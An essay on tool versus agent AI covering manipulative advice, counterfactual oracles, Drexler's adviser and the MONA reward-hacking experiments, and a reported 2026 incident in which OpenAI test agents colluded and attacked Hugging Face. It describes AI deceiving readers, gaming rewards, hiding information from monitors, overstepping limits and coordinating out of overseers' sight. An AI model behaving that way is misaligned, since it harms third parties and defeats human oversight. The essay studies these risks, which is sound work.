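The LessWrong commenter Viliam_Bur gave a well-known example of an answer that achieves its goal through the reader's reaction. In Yudkowsky's simplified version, from *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system answers that there is no cure, that the patient will certainly die soon, and that the report is 99.999 percent reliable. It has predicted that the patient will commit suicide in response, which would end the disease at no cost.

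Another commenter objected that if suicide counts as getting rid of the disease, the answer that the patient can't get rid of it is false. A reply explained that the designers might have asked for the cheapest technically correct answer. In that case, the suicide affects the score only because it makes the forecast of death come true cheaply. The example therefore works only if the program scores the truth of its forecasts after people have read them. A program that checked its forecast against the patient's prospects without the report would not score higher for giving the false prognosis.

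Yudkowsky used the example to argue that no obvious way of scoring explanations is safe.

| What the program scores | What can win |
|---|---|
| How accurate the reader's beliefs turn out to be | A grim forecast that comes true because the reader believes it |
| How good the final outcome is by the program's definition | A false prediction that leads the reader to that outcome |
| How happy the reader is | A message that persuades the reader to take drugs |

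The false road closure belongs in the middle row. Combining the criteria helps somewhat, since the closure fails on accuracy and the deadly prognosis fails on outcomes. But if the program adds the scores, a large enough improvement in the outcome can outweigh a lie. If it instead picks the accurate message with the best outcome, it will choose the slanted message about S.

Drivers can find out that the closure is false by looking at the road. Yudkowsky's examples of the chess computer and the protein show that people often can't check an explanation this way. The planner could claim almost anything about how the protein folds, and a reader with no independent evidence couldn't tell if the claim was chosen for its effect.

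Karnofsky proposed printing the plan with a fixed procedure that maximizes nothing. In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky raised the difficulty that the procedure has to decide which effects are worth printing. He imagined a plan that frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. A program that doesn't know people value music may leave this out. If its designers tell it to list every changed file, it should arguably list changes to its own files too, and a complete account of all consequences would never end.

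An honest summary therefore needs some model of what readers care about, but it doesn't need a score for what they will do. A program could rank the facts about a plan by how much each would matter to the reader, whether it favors the plan or not. The loss of the music would then rank near the top, even though it makes people less likely to accept the plan. If the program instead ranked facts by how much they raise acceptance, the loss would come last.

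### Tools that leave the reader out

Many useful programs contain no model of the reader. One commenter in the 2012 discussion noted that a calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2 even if the answer will drive the user to suicide. The commenter expected a superintelligent calculator to answer harder questions without starting to care about anything its programmers had left out.

The comment is correct about programs whose criterion refers only to numbers, roads or chess positions. However long such a program searches, it won't find that a false statement would raise its score, because $P(a \mid m)$ is not part of its calculation. But because it ignores the reader, it also has no protection against giving harmful answers. If its designers include the reader's reaction in the score, the program will use that reaction in whatever way raises the score.

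An adviser on medicine or management cannot leave people out so completely, but it may be possible to give a system knowledge of people without the task of influencing them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and a narrow task. One of its examples is translation, which improves when the software knows more about the subject and the people in a text. The software's score can still depend only on how well it renders the original.

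### Drexler's adviser

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a task. One chapter asks whether a very capable adviser would have to manipulate its clients. Drexler thinks it would if developers optimized its advice to produce results in the world. Advice produces results only if people accept it, so the adviser would at least distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks so that they accept it.

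He proposes optimizing advice for the results it would produce if the client accepted it. In the formula, this means keeping $V(a)$ and dropping $P(a \mid m)$. The expected result of taking an action doesn't depend on how likely the client is to take it, so changing the client's mind no longer raises the score.

The change produces a tie between the two messages about R and S, because drivers arrive in 30 minutes whether they follow the honest message or the false one. The score no longer favors the false message, but it doesn't favor the honest one either, so something else has to break the tie, such as a fixed display routine or a separate check on accuracy.

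For Drexler's argument to work, the program must also estimate what would happen if any given client took R, whoever the message attracts. Suppose half of all drivers are fast and would take 26 minutes on R, while the others would take 34, so the average is still 30. A message that calls R a road for confident drivers might attract only the fast ones, who would average 26 minutes. If the program scores messages by how well their followers do, it will rank this one above a plain recommendation, although it has not found a better road.

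Drexler also suggests that advisers offer several options, because people often can't reduce their preferences to one number. Suppose R has a toll of $6, S is free, and a third road takes 45 minutes and has a toll of $2. S is faster and cheaper than the third road, so the planner drops the third and shows R and S with their times and prices. This rule, known as Pareto optimality, removes options that are worse in some respect and better in none. It doesn't determine whether saving ten minutes is worth $6, so it doesn't give the program a single best road to promote.

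In his chapter on engineering design, one component generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the client's objectives, while a separate component talks with the client. He argues that developers would select each component for doing its own task efficiently, and that any other activity would make it less efficient. That is plausible for the component that scores bridges or circuits. The conversational component is a greater concern, because a company might judge it by how often clients approve the proposals.

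Drexler recognizes that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the ones whose advice is most appealing, and he compares them to news stories that attract attention by being false. In such a market, customers and companies do the selecting by keeping the advisers that people find most persuasive, even if no single program scores its messages by acceptance. Drexler expects the leading concern to be people who use AI to deceive others for profit and power, and he thinks the countermeasures will probably need AI as well.

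### An oracle that earns its reward when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from much more pessimistic assumptions. They assume that a question-answering oracle is an agent that maximizes its reward, that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it, and that release would bring the highest reward available. An ordinary oracle would then always give such an answer.

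Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward that does not depend on the reader's reaction. It answers questions about a quantity $F$ that somebody can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.

1. The oracle produces an answer $o$.
2. A random event, which they call an erasure, happens with a small probability, say one time in a hundred.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people see its answer.
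4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of $F$, compares it with $o$, and gives the oracle a reward for accuracy.

Suppose the reward after an erasure is $-(F-o)^2$, which is highest when the answer is exactly right. If $E$ stands for the erasure, the expected reward is

$$-P(E)\left[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(o - \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]\big)^2\right].$$

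Nobody reads $o$ after an erasure, so $o$ cannot affect $F$. The oracle therefore cannot control the first term in the brackets, and its best answer is $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody sees the forecast. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because people read it only when the reward is always zero. Making erasures rarer shrinks every answer's expected reward by the same factor, without changing which answer is best.

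The deadly prognosis would fail under this rule. After an erasure the patient never reads the report, so a false forecast of imminent death would remain false.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased but stayed well above zero when they were published, because it never trained on the published cases.

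A forecaster that scored itself on published results could instead predict 10.5 for the same company, and the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. This forecast would be perfectly accurate, but it would also have raised the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy so that its forecasts don't influence the outcomes they predict.

The loss of accuracy is welcome when people ask about a danger, because they want a warning that helps them prevent it, even though preventing it makes the warning false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks. An oracle designed to be right after publication would tend to avoid warnings that prevent the harm they predict, whereas the counterfactual oracle describes what would happen if nobody were warned.

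### Questions the counterfactual oracle cannot answer

The answers are only as good as the measurements that follow an erasure. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle is asked whether a medical treatment works, and the reward favors a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure happens. The automatic system must also be impossible to manipulate, since it is the only source of reward.

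This makes open-ended advice hard to get. Suppose a hospital asks for a plan to reduce waiting times. After an erasure nobody may read the plan, so the staff cannot try it, and the automatic system has no result to score. The staff could write ten plans and ask for a forecast of each, if they were prepared to carry out any plan whose question was erased. But the most valuable thing Karnofsky wanted from a general adviser was a plan that people had not thought of.

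Armstrong and O'Rourke also rule out asking a second oracle for an answer after an erasure. If the first oracle can predict that people will read the second one's answer, its own best answer describes a world that the second oracle has influenced. The design was meant to produce a forecast for a world that no oracle has influenced.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer. Users can then read every answer, but the system still chooses each one as if they could not. This works only if designers can specify that model and make the system plan with it. The 2017 version needs a random event and a reward rule, which are simpler to build.

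Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. A planner that can display only "R" or "S" cannot claim that S is closed. But people read the answers before the outcome is known, so the answers can still affect it. If the oracle is rewarded for naming the stock that will rise most in a week, the best choice may be one whose price will jump because the oracle named it. Answers that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. Two oracles that each give a safe five-bit answer can produce 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked.

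### Probabilities in place of chosen statements

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" with one component that generates theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would estimate how likely a statement is, and would not select statements for their effects. If a driver asked whether S was closed, it would report a probability of, say, 1 percent, regardless of which road the driver would then take.

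This works well for questions whose answers don't depend on the reader, but forecasts of human behavior bring back the ambiguity in Karnofsky's prediction step. Suppose S has a 60 percent chance of a jam if nobody sees a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast lower that chance by 5 points because drivers avoid the road. A published forecast of 60 percent would be wrong, since the chance would fall to 30 percent, while a published forecast of 40 percent would be right. So 60 percent is the correct chance of a jam if no forecast is published, and 40 percent is the correct forecast to publish.

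Some questions have more than one correct published answer, because publishing an answer can change the outcome. If a forecaster gives a bank with nervous customers a 5 percent chance of collapse, the customers may stay calm and the chance may really be 5 percent. If the forecaster says 90 percent, they may rush to withdraw their money and make 90 percent correct. Since both forecasts can be accurate, choosing between them requires another rule, and any such rule, including one that prefers the bank to survive, selects a statement for its effect. The designers can avoid the choice by asking for the probability of collapse if nobody were to read the answer, as in the counterfactual oracle design.

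A person outside the system can also reintroduce the selection. Someone who asks the system how likely drivers are to take R after each of a thousand messages, and then sends the most effective one, has rebuilt the message-scoring planner. Tallinn made the same objection to Karnofsky's two-line predictor, which anybody could connect to a master program with a goal. The probabilities may be honest, and the deception comes from the person or program that chooses what to ask and what to send. Keeping the predictor free of goals still helps, because somebody then has to set up the deception.

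### Plans that are dangerous when honestly described

Scoring plans by their results and reporting them truthfully removes the incentive to mislead the reader, but it doesn't make the plans safe. Drexler notes that preventing manipulation doesn't rule out options that satisfy a goal in a perverse way, and that avoiding them depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

The patient's question illustrates both problems. A program that scores plans by cost and by whether the disease ends might rank suicide first, because it costs nothing. If the program describes that plan accurately, the patient sees that it is absurd and rejects it. The criterion is as bad as in Viliam_Bur's version, but the patient can recognize the danger because the program doesn't conceal it.

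An honest display doesn't protect anyone from a danger the program failed to predict. Suppose the program recommends a protein that it predicts will cure a cancer, but the protein also destroys the liver. Scoring the plan as if the patient will accept it wouldn't help, because accepting it causes the harm. Laboratory tests might reveal the problem, but they would do little against a message-scoring program that can score well by persuading doctors to skip them.

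Drexler suggests using a model of human disapproval to drop options with predictable and excessive side effects. This can filter out the suicide and the overwritten music if the model predicts how people would judge a full and plain description of the plan. But if it predicts how they will react to whatever description the program writes, the program can pass the filter by making the description more appealing.

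An honest plan may affect people other than the person who reads it. In the 2012 example of the drive to Albany, sending manipulative emails to other drivers would shorten the trip. A program that scores plans could recommend the emails and describe them accurately to its user. The user would know about the deception and could refuse to send the emails, but the other drivers would depend on the user to refuse.

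## From showing an answer to carrying it out

A user can refuse to send manipulative emails only if the program has not already sent them. Karnofsky's case for tool mode therefore depends on how programmers build software. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that wherever programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can choose tool mode for what follows. He believed that most or all modern software already allows this.

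He accepted that some routes to AGI might not, such as a "black box" copy of a human brain that its makers then enhance. But nobody could design such a system's goals by hand, so neither the institute's plans nor his own would work for it. He asked his critics to name a kind of AI whose goals programmers could write but whose execution step they could not replace.

### Adding the parts of an agent one at a time

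Language models pass a simple version of this test. A language model only produces text. When it operates a computer, a surrounding program, often called a harness, reads the text, runs any commands in it and feeds the results back to the model. Without the harness, the same model only displays the commands.

This also lets developers build an agent in stages. Suppose a user's script keeps crashing. The model writes 16 possible fixes, a reward model scores them, and the program picks the highest-scoring one.

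| What the programmer has added | What happens to the top-scoring fix | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The program displays it | Selection |
| Execution | The program runs it once and stops | Selection, with an effect on the world |
| Execution, observation and repetition | The program runs it, reads the new error message and chooses another fix | Control |
| All of these and memory | The program also keeps a record of what it has tried | Control that can follow a longer plan |

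Karnofsky's agent mode adds only execution. The user no longer makes the decision, but the program does not yet steer anything, because it gets no feedback on whether the fix worked. Selection becomes control in the third row, where the program chooses its second command based on the result of the first. Each command now changes the situation in which the next one runs. Control does not require memory, since a thermostat controls a room without any, but a program without memory might keep repeating the same failed fix.

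The program still selects among 16 candidates on each turn of the loop, just as a chess engine in play mode selects among possible moves on each turn. The loop is also a second search, because it actually runs the selected commands until the result passes the test for stopping. Suppose the script can't be fixed, and one in every 100 commands that the program selects is a shortcut the user would forbid, such as deleting the check that reports the crash. A ranker that displays one suggestion will display the shortcut 1 percent of the time, and the user can reject it. A loop that has the same 1 percent chance of selecting the shortcut on each turn, but runs up to 200 commands, will try it with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 percent. The crash report then disappears, so the loop stops and announces success.

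A person can also carry out a system's suggestions and report the results back to it, as a chess player does by copying an engine's every move. A user who runs every command a chatbot suggests and pastes every error message back into the chat supplies the execution, observation and repetition, while the chat serves as memory.

### The economic case for agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), accepted that people could build tool AIs but argued that agents would displace these tools. The title's "want" is a figure of speech for pressure on the people who build and buy the systems.

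Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person's approval takes a share $h$ of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times faster. Suppose a program takes 60 seconds to propose a trade and a person takes 60 seconds to approve it. Making the program 100 times faster cuts the total from 120 seconds to 60.6. Approval then takes almost all of the remaining time, so each improvement in the program makes removing the person more attractive.

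People may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the engine suggested. According to Branwen, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

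Users also usually want a result more than advice about it. A driver, for example, would rather be driven to the destination than given directions. Branwen expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the spread of agents in some fields without removing the pressure to use them.

This is a prediction about markets, so it does not contradict Karnofsky's claim that tool mode is possible. It also treats the choice as more binary than it has to be. A reader who works in high-frequency trading replied that there are many options between a program that only advises and one that is fully autonomous. For example, designers of trading programs tightly restrict which actions the programs can take.

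### Choosing what to compute and what to learn from

Branwen also challenges the separation itself, arguing that an agent can always match a tool, because it can learn to take no action except reporting, and can do better wherever actions help. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. More interestingly, actions help even with pure calculation, because a program has to choose what to compute, for how long, and which examples to learn from.

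Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it chooses each test itself, it can start at 500 degrees, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in about ten. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites mathematical results of this kind, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

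The same pattern appears at many levels. Neural networks work better when they can give more weight to the relevant parts of an input, and some use more computation on hard cases. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from positions that had not appeared in human games.

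Many of these "actions" don't affect anything outside the program. A network that concentrates on one corner of a photograph is controlling its own computation, and Skalse's objection to Bostrom applies here too, because managing a computation well is different from steering the environment. Branwen answered that there is no sharp boundary, only layers between the core of an algorithm and the furthest part of its environment, and that a program can do more if it controls more layers. The layers differ greatly in risk, though. Choosing which stored photograph to study next affects nobody, but choosing which laboratory test to run or which website to query has effects outside the program.

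Karnofsky's proposal moves through these layers gradually. He suggested that people could let his tool go beyond its few predetermined queries over time, by no longer reviewing particular kinds of data collection once experience had shown that they worked as intended. Each step seems reasonable, but after enough of them the tool runs queries, reads the results and chooses new queries without anybody's approval. Its calculating step is then a loop of the kind in the third row of the table.

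The history of language models supports parts of both positions. These models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that somebody else had collected, which is closer to a tool's training than to an agent's. But Branwen later added that GPT-3, trained this way, could imitate agents well because its training text was full of people pursuing goals.

### A script that answers a request for paperclips

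A tool can also recommend that its user make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a post that grew out of a conversation with the researcher Daniel Dewey, argues that if someone asks a tool for the most efficient plan to reach a goal, the plan should make good use of everything that person controls, including the AI. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge of the task.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) turns this into a story. Its main character has built a language model that predicts text, remembers nothing between runs and can do about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. The model has no wants, and its training never rewarded it for gathering resources. The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short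 script. The script asks the model for a list of ideas, asks it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of the code.

The user reads the script, understands it and decides not to run it. The essay then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen orders. Or one of the programs it started might have begun to measure the remaining time, another might have stored the results in a database, and the collection might have grown into a swarm that improved itself and pursued paperclips regardless of the consequences. On this view, being very good at finding effective answers is dangerous because some of the most effective answers are agents.

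By the table's criteria, the original script is not yet a controller. It has execution and repeats its steps for every idea on the list, but it never passes the results of one idea back to the model. The programs that add observation and memory appear only in the imagined continuation, and everything frightening in the story happens after they appear.

One commenter objected that the essay starts from a high-level intuition, builds elaborate explanations around it and presents them as an argument. In particular, the commenter called the idea that agency is independent of optimization power clearly false on any reasonable definition of the terms. The objection is fair for the second half of the essay, which offers no evidence that the swarm would get past its first errors. That half also concludes that all models will eventually kill people through agents, which a story about one script cannot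 establish. The narrower claim, that a text predictor asked for an effective plan may write a program that acts, does not depend on a metaphor.

Another reader pointed out that most extremely precise outputs, such as the length of a piece of wood measured to the atom, are harmless. The essay's author agreed that the measurement is safe, but said this is because its domain allows little else. A route planner is safe for a similar reason.

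The user's refusal matters more than the essay's author allows. He or she concedes that refusing would have been hard if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the script run. The model offered the script as a useful answer and did nothing to make it persuasive, so the user could catch the problem by reading it normally. In Karnofsky's terms, the system was in tool mode and the approval step worked. The author replies with cases in which approval would not help, such as a model whose improvements to computers make it easier for somebody else to build a dangerous AI. These dangers come from useful knowledge, and a human adviser could cause them too.

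### Training each step without its later consequences

A programmer can leave out the execution step, but the model's training may already have involved execution. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts each action according to everything that follows it, so an early step can become more likely because of what it makes possible later. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training removes that connection.

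Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step $i$ to maximize its own reward plus all later rewards,

$$r_i + \sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count less. MONA trains it to maximize only $r^I_i + r^A_i$. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only one whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

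The method targets multi-step reward hacks, which no single step can accomplish. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which such hacks were possible.

In the first, a small language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. An automatic judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

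In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one example, it described a teacher's finances favorably when the applicant was Welsh and skeptically when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

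The third was a simple grid on which an agent pushes blocks into a hole for one point each, minus 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game when it sees the first block go in. If pushing in one block takes 10 steps, the agent earns 0.9 points. If it first uses one block to block the camera's view and then pushes in both, taking 30 steps, it earns 1.7. Agents that optimized over a long horizon learned to block the camera. The agent with a horizon of one step did not, because blocking the camera earned nothing at that step and the approval score did not favor it.

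These results fit the idea that short-horizon selection avoids exploits that need preparation. But when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval score with one based on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, the trained model again hid nationality in the summary's tone. MONA also doesn't stop single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also still gains from misleading the overseer about the current step, so the approval score has the same weakness as any score based on a reader's reaction.

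The experiments are small, and the researchers designed them to make cheating possible. They told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. In one run of the loan task, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so the experiment is weak evidence that the monitor taught it to conceal. The researchers also expect MONA to reduce performance. A move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder, would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They considered the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

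The loan experiment does not fit neatly into a division between tools and agents. The summary is only text, and another step reads it. Training on the result of the reader's decision made the summary manipulative. A system in tool mode could have the same fault if its developers trained it on what users did after reading its answers. An agent that runs commands could avoid the fault if its developers trained each step by the MONA method.

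### What companies built

Karnofsky thought that tool mode "ought to be our default picture" of AGI. Some people had told him that a team would build an agent to gain power ahead of its rivals. He answered that conventional wisdom considers it extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before being very sure it will be helpful. He thought a programmer who did so would be shortsighted and greedy, and that the right response would be security measures to stop such launches.

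Commenters under his objection doubted that this caution would last. They pointed to autopilots and a robot that cleaned one commenter's living room, and argued that better technology would not reduce the demand for agents.

The commenters were closer to what happened. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents as a routine part of the company's work, including coding agents for its staff and products in which several agents cooperate on a task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, give some idea of the scale in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that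 on July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a set of cybersecurity tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. That figure counts test runs, not customers, but these agents did more than report an answer and wait.

OpenAI's public products include an automatic review system that can flag dangerous actions, so a program now does part of the checking that Karnofsky's approval step assigned to a person. OpenAI did not use this system in the July 2026 tests.

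### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In those tests, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and OpenAI connected the activity to the attack a day later.

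Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in the set, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

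Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, adds that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI puts more weight on agents trying to look up solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. METR's account rests on more direct reading of the agents' reasons than OpenAI's. But the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they say were often unreliable. They also covered only the days up to July 13 and did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

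OpenAI names four patterns that contributed: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. One agent noted that it had no permission to attack an outside company and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left.

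Of these patterns, persistence is the one a loop explains best. An agent that can keep trying, and that stops only when it expects to pass, will work through its legitimate options and reach the forbidden ones, as with the script that nobody could fix. The incident also weakens the case for erasing memory between runs, a remedy that works for route planners, because an agent that can write anything to a place that lasts can acquire a memory its designers left out. Unauthorized communication usually began when an agent left itself a note in an outside system and other agents found it. The main channel was a service that OpenAI had provided so that agents could install software, much like the safe, predetermined queries that Karnofsky allowed his tool.

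None of this could have happened with a program that ranked the same models' replies and displayed the best one, because it would have run no commands and received no results. The reports don't compare the two. The closest evidence is a later test in which OpenAI ran its models on the same kind of task with the instructions and harness of its public ChatGPT product. Their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Those models were still agents, so the test shows how much instructions and a harness can change a model's behavior within a loop. It doesn't show whether a ranker built on a model whose training had strengthened cheating would rank a dishonest plan first more often.
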